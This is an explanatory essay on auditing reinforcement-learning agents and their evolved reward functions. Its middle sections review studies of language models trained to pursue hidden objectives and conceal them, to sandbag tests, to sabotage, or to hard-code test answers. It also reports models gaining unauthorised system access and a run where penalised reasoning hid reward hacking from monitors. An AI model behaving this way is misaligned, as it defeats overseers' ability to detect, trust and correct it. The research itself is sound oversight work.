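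The researcher first looked for the agent's current goal in its internal activity. Probes on that activity could predict the agent's next achievement or the next item it would collect, but probes that received only the agent's observation did just as well. For example, if an agent with no wood is standing next to a tree, it's easy to guess that it will collect wood next. Editing the activity with the probes also didn't redirect the agent.

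In the second attempt, the researcher looked for the goal in the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, while keeping changes to the weights small. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make it score as well on the new task as the fully retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two tasks usually made it pursue both. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons.

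The researcher concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, which training could strengthen, rather than a general ability to reason towards whatever goal it was given. That seems right, though a failed search with linear probes can't rule out a goal stored in some other form. The bigger limitation for an auditor is that the method finds the weights that serve a known reward, so it doesn't identify an unknown goal from the weights.

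### Do agents pursue their reward?

These experiments bear on the disagreement between Alex Turner and Gwern over whether agents end up optimising reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens habits, and CoinRun fits this view quite well. Running right had led to reward thousands of times, so the agent ran right, past the coin and even through the wall. The maze agent, which Turner helped to study, looks like a collection of tendencies that nearby cheese or a familiar corner can trigger. The Craftax agent looks similar. If Turner is right, an auditor who reads a reward weight should also ask in which situations the agent received that reward.

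The opposing argument is that such habits survive only because training never exposed them. An agent that runs past coins loses reward as soon as some training levels have coins in the middle. Each time training becomes more varied, another substitute for the reward fails somewhere and gets weaker. Only the reward itself, or whatever directly causes it, never fails, and a capable agent might work out what that is and plan for it in new situations. The results with randomly placed coins support at least the first half of this argument. So does the Sokoban agent, which plans how to reach the targets it is rewarded for. The step penalty is the only part of its reward missing from that planning.

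However, the 2020 CoinRun network could at most have pursued something visible that predicted reward, such as the coin, rather than reward itself, because it saw one image at a time and the reward wasn't in it. By contrast, Seaquest shows the score on the screen, and the agents that Wang and colleagues trained with evolved cooperation rewards received their latest extra reward as an input. An agent that sees such a number could learn to pursue the number itself. Researchers could test this by building levels where the displayed number rises in one place and the usual source of points is in another, and seeing which the agent goes to.

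The habit view's predictions have so far been more accurate for small agents trained in narrow worlds. It is less clear that the view will hold for agents that plan, train in many environments and can observe their own reward.

### Goals inherited from ancestors

Population-based training further complicates this search because an agent can inherit a routine that its ancestors learned under an old reward table, and it could inherit a goal the same way.

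The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them with a different object as the goal. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores.

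Values from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which the agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal changes the feature values $\mathbf{w}$ like this:

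$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} + \frac{V - \phi\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 for each feature of the goal and 0 for the others, and $V$ is the value at which the goal is attractive enough that training stops raising it. Take $V = 4$ and an agent that starts with no preferences:

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
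|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Then a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

After the second stage, the agent goes for black crosses as reliably as training requires. But it would choose a red cross over a black one, even though only black crosses have recently earned it reward. Nobody could predict this preference from the final reward function. Reversing the order of the stages reverses the preference.

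The full model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, fitted the behaviour of 298 agents better than a version that used only the last training stage. A version that used both stages but left out their order did nearly as well, so the goals an agent trained on seem to matter more than their order. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same algorithm and type of network.

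PBT differs from this in two ways that could weaken old goals. It changes reward weights in small steps instead of replacing one goal with another, and the events rewarded earlier keep happening. A Capture the Flag agent whose ancestors learned to chase flags under a large pick-up weight still picks up flags in every match, so later training keeps adjusting that behaviour. The habit should weaken if chasing flags starts to reduce the agent's reward, and selection should remove agents that lose matches because of it.

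An inherited goal that doesn't hurt performance in the training matches is harder to remove, because neither the reward nor the fitness measure reveals it. It could even spread by hitchhiking, as a reward weight can. The CoinRun agents' habit of running right was similarly harmless until researchers moved the coin.

Nobody seems to have run a test like this on agents trained with evolved reward weights. It would require saved copies of the networks along the lineage as well as the reward tables. Researchers could put each ancestor in matches that separate the rewarded events, for example by placing an opponent it can tag on one side and a flag it can pick up but never capture on the other. If a preference for the flag appeared while the pick-up weight was large and persisted after the weight fell, they could go back to the ancestor just before the preference appeared and retrain several copies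 with a smaller weight. If the preference still appeared, the large weight wasn't its cause.

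## An audit with a known answer: language models with planted objectives

An inspector who concludes that an agent is trying to capture flags rather than win usually has no known answer to check that conclusion against. An auditing game provides one. A red team trains a model to pursue a secret objective, and blue teams examine the model and try to identify the objective. The result measures how good the auditors and their tools are.

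The best-studied auditing games use language models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. None of them involves an evolved reward, so applying their results to evolved rewards means extrapolating from a different kind of system.

### A model trained to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Anthropic's Claude with a secret objective: to write whatever reward models score highly, even when users would be worse off. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training worked:

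1. The model trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases in conversation.
3. The same stage taught it to conceal that it was doing so.

The five remaining biases make it possible to check what the model learned. A model that pursues high scores would show them because it has read that reward models score them highly, while a model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model also exploited the held-out biases after training on pairs of high-scoring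 and low-scoring answers, but not after training only to imitate high-scoring answers. So the red team can't assume the model has the planted objective either, and has to test for it much as researchers tested CoinRun agents by moving the coin.

### Three teams out of four

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated Marks and colleagues' model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and failed despite extensive efforts.

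Three kinds of method contributed to such audits:

- **Behavioural probing** means prompting the model in many ways and looking for odd patterns. One trick is to have it write the user's next message, because it had learned secrecy only in the role of the assistant. Marks and colleagues found that this revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples. Asking it to continue a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%.
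- **Training-data search** means looking for documents that would explain an oddity, using a search engine that matches meaning rather than exact words.
- **Sparse autoencoders** picked out features of the network's activity that were active when the model was exploiting a bias, even on innocuous requests.

One team's failure is weak evidence that access determines the outcome, since teams also differ in skill. The same human auditors also can't repeat the game with the same model, because they learn the answer the first time.

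### Replaying the game with AI auditors

Researchers can run an AI auditor from scratch as many times as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

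The training documents seem to have mattered a great deal in these repeated runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may have worked partly as an indirect way of searching those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built a tool that does not use the documents. One copy of the target model turns a snapshot of its internal activity into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with this tool and no training data to search found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

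That is a real advance, but the auditors were largely recovering information from the model's training documents. An auditor won this version of the game by showing that the model had learned of its biases as a documented phenomenon, and some of the successful descriptions named the Oxford study. The tool's two copies also started from the target's own weights, which had been trained on the documents.

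Finding a model's odd behaviours is also different from finding the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes altered models describe their own learned behaviours. The Llama replica described 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and two without it, but none of its descriptions stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores. The activity-to-text tool, by contrast, helped auditors connect a bias to its cause but didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found.

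Small changes in the concealment training can defeat a method. Sheshadri and colleagues tested both role-playing tricks on the replica, taking 100 samples with each, and found that they stopped working almost entirely. If the first trick's true confession rate were 1.2%, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no confessions in 100 samples, so its failure is weak evidence that it had stopped working. If the second trick's rate were 11.4%, the chance would be about one in 200,000, so that trick really had stopped working.

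### How the training method changes the odds

A single target can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 targets, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. All the models were then trained not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

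An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| A helper AI writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
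| A helper AI sets up many chances for the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| A helper AI writes many scraps of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

The last figure comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who report 53% for the next-best tool. Text continuation scored 58% in the benchmark's own results, so the adapter's lead may be negligible.

The way each behaviour was trained into the model had a much larger effect, which the averages don't show. Text continuation succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs for the two groups of models trained on documents. Because the four groups are equal in size, its average for the models trained on demonstrations must be about 31%. That makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can reproduce them when it continues text.

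Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group (trained on documents, with milder secrecy training) and 22.2% on the hardest (trained on demonstrations, with stronger secrecy training). In the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none of the others beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some failures came from how the auditor used its evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders pointed to features for competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. However, allowing ten guesses makes the audits look more useful than they are, because an auditor with nine wrong hypotheses and one right one would still have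 to identify the right one before anyone could act on the report.

### Innocent models in the line-up

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models and asked them to identify which were sandbagging, or underperforming on tests of ability that they could pass. Two were sandbagging and three were not. Without the innocent models, an auditor who flagged every model would have looked competent. The red team could also train in harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to draw suspicion.

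After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one of the two sandbagging models but had also wrongly flagged all three normal models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the second sandbagger, because a single worked example was enough to restore its performance. But training sometimes improved the normal models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

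Auditing worked much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. A human researcher using an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

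### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* exploits this by comparing a model's weights before and after that training, and reports that the change in behaviour is concentrated in the dominant direction of the weight difference.

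Anthropic's recent experience suggests that faults nobody planted can be harder to audit. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. When its researchers later searched the training process for the source of the biased reasoning, they found no single root cause.

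### What carries over to an evolved reward

An evolved reward is more like these unplanted faults than like the Oxford study. Marks and colleagues could state their objective in a sentence, and the training documents repeated it in plain English. Nobody writes the objective behind an evolved reward table, and it may have no short description. An auditor searching the training record would find numbers and match results, but no document explaining them.

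The high success rates on models trained on documents are therefore weak evidence about evolved rewards. The models trained on demonstrations are a closer comparison, because they learned from behaviour alone, and the tools did poorly on them. Even those results may overstate how well the tools would work on an evolved reward, since someone chose each demonstration to illustrate a behaviour that already had a name.

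Many of the tools also need a model that can produce text, and a Capture the Flag agent can't continue a sentence or describe its habits. These tools might work on language models trained in a population, such as those of Xu and colleagues, if their reward evolved too.

Other findings do seem to transfer to evolved rewards. Access to the training record helped auditors of the planted models. The equivalent record for an evolved reward is its lineage, which exists only if the training system saved it. An agent that began as a random network has no finished earlier version to compare its weights with. A saved ancestor could serve instead, although many thousands of games of training might separate it from the agent.

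One newer method could apply to agents that don't use language. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied five models with hidden behaviours and five controls that ten standard prompting attacks couldn't tell apart. They trained each model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small random share of the trainable weights. The models that already had the behaviour learned it more readily. In the open model Qwen3.6, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, changing 5% of these weights produced 64% of the effect of changing all of them. For two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in the model, the figure was zero.

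An auditor could do something similar with a game agent by briefly retraining a few of its weights on a reward for the suspected habit, then comparing it with an agent from another population. But the auditor would have to suspect the habit first, and Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Evolved rewards are also easier to audit in some ways. The designers can give auditors the reward table, and ordinary population-based training doesn't teach agents to hide anything. In that respect, the task is more like finding the overt saboteurs than finding the sandbaggers.

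### A blind test on evolved rewards

In the missing experiment, the red team would plant a flaw in the fitness measure and let evolution shape the reward functions. They could evolve ten populations of robots in the simulated warehouse. For five of them, fitness would be the number of different parcels delivered. For the other five, it would be the number of times any parcel crosses a sensor at the hatch, so a robot could score repeatedly by taking a parcel back and delivering it again. All ten reward functions would have weights for picking up a parcel, delivering it, and taking one back from the hatch.

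The red team would first have to check that the robots in the flawed populations had found the trick, as Marks and colleagues' design allowed for held-out biases. Some populations might never discover it. In others, the robots might have inherited the trick from an ancestor and use it even though nothing in their final reward table stands out.

Different groups of auditors would then get different evidence, and none would know how the populations differed:

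| Group | Robots | Final reward weights | Saved lineage | Fitness code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth group matters because a real auditor would ask to see the fitness measure, and reading it might be the quickest way to find the flaw. If the other groups knew that five populations were flawed, their chance of identifying all five by guessing would be 1 in 252.

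The sound populations would test whether the auditors mistake drift for cheating. The weight for taking parcels back could easily rise by chance in a sound population too. An auditor who treats every such rise as a sign of cheating would accuse innocent robots, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors accused innocent models.

One sentence may not be enough to describe an evolved objective, so the auditors' answers should include predictions. They could forecast how many different parcels the robots will deliver in a warehouse where the robots can't reach back through the hatch, and how that number will change after another thousand shifts of training. The first forecast tests how well the auditors understand the policy, and the second how well they understand the reward.

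Two earlier studies resemble parts of this design. In the BIRD study, the raters who spotted the flailing humanoids found a flaw in a benchmark reward, but nobody had planted it, and the raters weren't outsiders. Capture the Flag used outside professional testers, but they were looking for ways to win rather than for a flaw in how the agents had been selected.

In the warehouse too, auditors might spot the trick within minutes by watching the robots, and then the reward table would add nothing. A harder version would use a flaw that the robots can exploit only in rare conditions, such as when the shelves are nearly empty. If the second group still did no better than the first, the final weights would not have helped the auditors, however easy they were to read.

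## What an audit would have to show

The blind test would measure how good auditors are in general. An auditor with one particular system to judge has a narrower job, such as deciding whether a robot from the simulated warehouse can carry parcels in a customer's building for a year with its policy frozen. "This robot can be trusted" is too vague to pass or fail. It has to be broken into claims that can:

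| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows which rewards trained the robot | Rerunning part of the lineage from the saved files gives similar behaviour | A missing ancestor, or a rerun that behaves differently |
| Selection set the weights being explained | They move further than dummy weights in repeated runs, and resetting them lowers fitness | Resetting them makes no difference in a large test |
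| The reward ranks outcomes acceptably outside the training warehouses | It agrees with people about pairs of shifts in new buildings | It scores dumping parcels above delivering them |
| The robot pursues what the reward pays for | It goes for the rewarded outcome when a test separates that outcome from its usual companions | It follows a repainted yellow line into a wall |
| Nobody selected on the evidence | Fresh tests, and a log of who saw which results | Test scores that fed into fitness or guided a redesign |

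A robot should behave acceptably if its reward ranks outcomes well and it pursues the outcomes the reward scores highly, but it can also behave acceptably when neither condition holds. In the original warehouse example, the reward favours dumping and the robot follows a line, yet the parcels arrive. An auditor of a frozen policy could therefore set the reward aside and test the robot directly. This would not be enough if the robot kept training in the customer's building, because the reward would then shape its later behaviour.

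### A record that someone else can rerun

Published work sets a low standard for records. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 studies that trained self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details. All four matter in calculating the total reward for a trip.

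Auditing an evolved reward requires a longer record that includes the starting weights, the mutation rule, the replacement rule and the saved lineage. One badly worded sentence can matter a lot, as the ambiguous 70% rule in Capture the Flag shows.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a standard document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It lists the kinds of feedback a system uses, the performance measures its designers considered, and their reasons for choosing the states, actions and rewards. It also sets out when the designers must update it, and is meant to be open to outside auditors and usable in court. Gilbert and colleagues argue that many risks in reinforcement learning come from how people specify the task, so checking the finished system's behaviour is not enough.

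Designers could not fill in part of the form for an evolved reward. Nobody can give a reason for a pickup weight of 1, because nobody chose it. The designers can still explain why they picked this fitness measure and why they fixed the signs, and they can list the events they left out. For the weights, they could honestly report the lineage and the results of any resets. The white paper proposes Reward Reports but offers no experiment showing that they help auditors catch more faults.

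European law already contains a similar requirement. Under the EU AI Act, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must state what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are. Makers of general-purpose models have had a comparable duty since August 2025. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it, so a provider needs to check the amended timetable. A game-playing agent would normally fall outside both groups, but a warehouse robot might count as high-risk if its software has a safety function.

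The Act's phrase "designed to optimise for" is ambiguous when the reward is evolved. It could mean the fitness measure, which people did design, or the reward function that trained the policy. A provider could therefore truthfully name only the fitness measure and leave out the reward for dumping parcels.

### What follows if a weight drifted

Mutation alone could have doubled or halved many of the Capture the Flag weights, so an auditor shouldn't explain a weight by its usefulness until someone has tested for selection. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that may eventually help, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a model's trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It deals with the behaviour of trained models, so someone would have to adapt it to reward weights that mutate and spread by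 copying.

If the pickup weight reached 1 through random drift, its value doesn't support the claim that robots need this reward to win, but further training would still push the robots towards the chute. An auditor can therefore forecast further training without ruling out drift, but needs to rule it out to argue that the weight is there because it does something useful.

### Eight checks on a reward function

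Knox and colleagues turned common mistakes in reward design into eight checks, which need no training runs. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

| Check | What it looks for | What turned up in the driving studies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of behaving instead of a result | 13 of 19 studies |
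| Preference order | A pair of trips that people would rank the other way round | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit that the reward pays for | A racing car that stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Results that the reward ignores | No count |
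| Redundant attributes | Results that the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent looks good | All 8 studies whose researchers explained their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | 9 of 10 studies |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Under seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, the car that crashed received a higher total because it had collected so much reward for progress on the way.

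The risk check adds a third trip, one that arrives safely, and asks how likely success must be before the reward favours setting out. At the break-even probability $p$,

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. Take an invented reward of 1 per kilometre and −100 for a collision, on a trip of 10 kilometres. Arriving is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0, and crashing halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95. The two sides balance when there are 9.5 safe trips for every crash. That comes to 95 kilometres of safe trips plus the 5 kilometres before the crash, or one collision every 100 kilometres. With this form of reward, the penalty is simply the number of kilometres that the designer will accept per crash. A penalty of 100 looks severe next to a reward of 1, but it approves of a car that crashes every 100 kilometres.

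The nine published rewards had this problem on a large scale. Even under the most cautious of them, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still be rated acceptable. Two caveats apply, though neither explains much of a 2,000-fold gap. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies ordinary teenagers' crash rate by 37, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

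Weak collision penalties can help early in training, because a beginner crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Population-based training can find a schedule like that by itself, but only the fitness function can push the weight to finish at its true value. If fitness counts a crash as ten lost points, selection won't favor a reward that treats it as worse.

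For an evolved reward, the checks on preferences and risk should start with the fitness measure, then move to the reward if training will continue. The trial-and-error check would flag every evolved reward, because evolution is automated trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning for rewards that exist only to help an agent learn, provided the designers define the real objective separately. Population-based training does have a separate objective, but their worry about overfitting still applies, since the Hungry-Thirsty rankings changed when the learner did.

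Passing one comparison does little to show that a reward function is sound. The clipped driving reward from REvolve would easily pass a test that compares crashing with staying parked, because a car parked on a clear road already earns the maximum. It would fail a test that compares the parked car with one that makes progress, since the moving car can't score any higher.

### Comparing rankings of whole trajectories

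Knox and colleagues needed only one pair of trips to expose seven rewards. With a larger set of pairs, an auditor can put a number on how often a reward agrees with people. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does this with a version of Kendall's tau, the measure Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's scores, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement.

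Comparing trajectories by total reward has an advantage over reading weights. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, potential shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so it can't change which total is higher. A reward whose individual entries look like noise can therefore still get a perfect score. However, shaping can change how short clips cut from the middle of an episode rank against each other.

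*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people set reward weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match one expert's choices between pairs of video clips. All of them could see each clip's total reward, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't. The group that saw it also found the work less taxing, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

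The difference is barely statistically significant, and the results were very uneven. The group of five had a mean success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Since success rates must fall between 0 and 1, one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The study is decent evidence that the score can help, and that experienced people who can see every clip's total still tend to get eight weights wrong.

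In an audit, the choice of pairs matters more than the score. Suppose a warehouse reward ranks 95 of 100 pairs the same way people do, with no ties, which gives it a high coefficient of 0.90. If only five of the pairs involve the rubbish chute, those could be the five it gets wrong. The auditor should list the disagreements by type and draw many of the pairs from buildings unlike the training warehouses. If human votes served as fitness, as in REvolve, different people should rank the pairs for the audit.

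### Reading a reward as evidence of intent

People can only rank trajectories they have thought of. Inverse reward design is a way to find where a reward function gives no useful guidance. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with the example of a robot whose designer tested it on grass and dirt. The reward function rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot then encounters lava, for which the designer never set a meaningful reward, it drives straight in.

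Their remedy is to treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wanted, made in a particular training environment. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the weights of the written reward, $w^*$ the weights of the intended one, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe the trajectory $\xi$ that the robot follows in that environment under the written reward, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward, given the written one.

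In the warehouse, suppose the customer wants either parcels delivered or shelves cleared, and the designer can reward either pickups or deliveries. Without a rubbish chute, both rewards lead to ten parcels being picked up and delivered. The designer would be equally likely to write either reward whichever outcome the customer wanted, so a reward for pickups is no evidence of what the customer wants.

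If a chute is added to the training warehouse, a robot rewarded for pickups dumps all ten parcels down it. With $\beta = 0.5$, a designer who wanted deliveries would write that reward with probability $1/(1+e^5)$, or 0.7%, while a designer who wanted clear shelves would write it half the time. An inspector who sees the pickup reward should now favour "clear the shelves" by about 75 to 1. The weights are the same with and without the chute, so the change in what an inspector can infer from them comes only from the training environment.

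In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid world, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously went around the lava, while one that took the reward literally drove through it. The method takes a lot of computation, because estimating how likely a designer was to write a given reward requires predicting the behaviour under many alternative rewards.

For an evolved reward, selection takes the designer's place. The assumption fits this case fairly well, since rewards survive by producing high fitness in training. It also implies that a weight on something that made no difference in training isn't evidence of anything, which matches the argument about drift. But the method would only recover the fitness measure, which the auditor can usually read directly. It seems more useful to apply the method to the fitness measure itself, because people wrote that with certain warehouses in mind. "Parcels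 crossing the sensor" may have been a good measure in buildings where no robot could reach back through the hatch.

The method can also lead an auditor to misinterpret rewards that compensate for a weak learner, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the robot as close to optimal. The worm-eating bird's large reward for novelty would then suggest that somebody valued variety, when it actually made up for the bird's lack of memory.

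### Does the agent pursue what the reward pays for?

Moving the coin in CoinRun is still the standard example of how to test this claim, because it separated two things that had always appeared together in training. Researchers can make a similar separation in language models by changing what the model believes. Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach a model what its grader rewards and what another authority wants, such as what its users prefer or the law requires. They repeated this at several stages of reinforcement learning and tracked which of the two the model favoured. A growing preference for the grader would suggest that the model is learning to seek reward instead of doing the intended task.

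vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this training, and the effect didn't appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result. It does suggest that an auditor can't borrow the answer from another system, even one trained in a similar way.

Warehouse robots don't read documents, so auditors would have to test them by changing the building. They could move a yellow line, open a chute, or put a hatch on a different wall. Training a new robot on the final reward would not be a conclusive test, since some rewards fail to train a new agent even when the original behaves well.

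### How much a good score proves

An agent that wins a selection contest probably owes part of its score to luck. Suppose 30 agents each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 matches. Luck alone gives their measured win rates a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The expected maximum of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring agent should measure about 60%, although it is no better than the others.

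If the agents really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. When true win rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score should be about 14 points above average, and about half of that lead should remain in a retest. The remedy in both cases is to retest the winner on matches that were not used to choose it. With 1,000 such matches, the standard deviation due to luck falls to 1.6 points.

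Small tests can even rank agents in the wrong order. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. Sampling error could explain the change, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points with 36 samples and 2 points with 500. In another of Verma's runs, the training reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a rising reward can't replace a separate test either.

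A different calculation applies when the auditor is looking for rare failures and finds none. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, an auditor can rule out a failure rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.) Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a company whose robots work 300 shifts a day could still see a failure every three or four days.

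The trials must be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 300 shifts in each of ten buildings, and the fault depends on a building's layout, the auditor has run only ten independent trials. Even if all ten are clean, the fault could occur in as many as 26% of buildings. If every test building has a yellow line from the shelves to the hatch, more shifts there won't show what the robot does without one.

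Selection can spoil this test too. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a team tests 30 such agents, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes. Reporting only that agent's clean record and leaving out the other 29 agents would be badly misleading, even if every number in the report were correct.

### Why the audit signal should stay out of fitness

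Building the audit into the selection process, so that evolution removes any agent that looks suspicious, has a problem that Google came across by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answers. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

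Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

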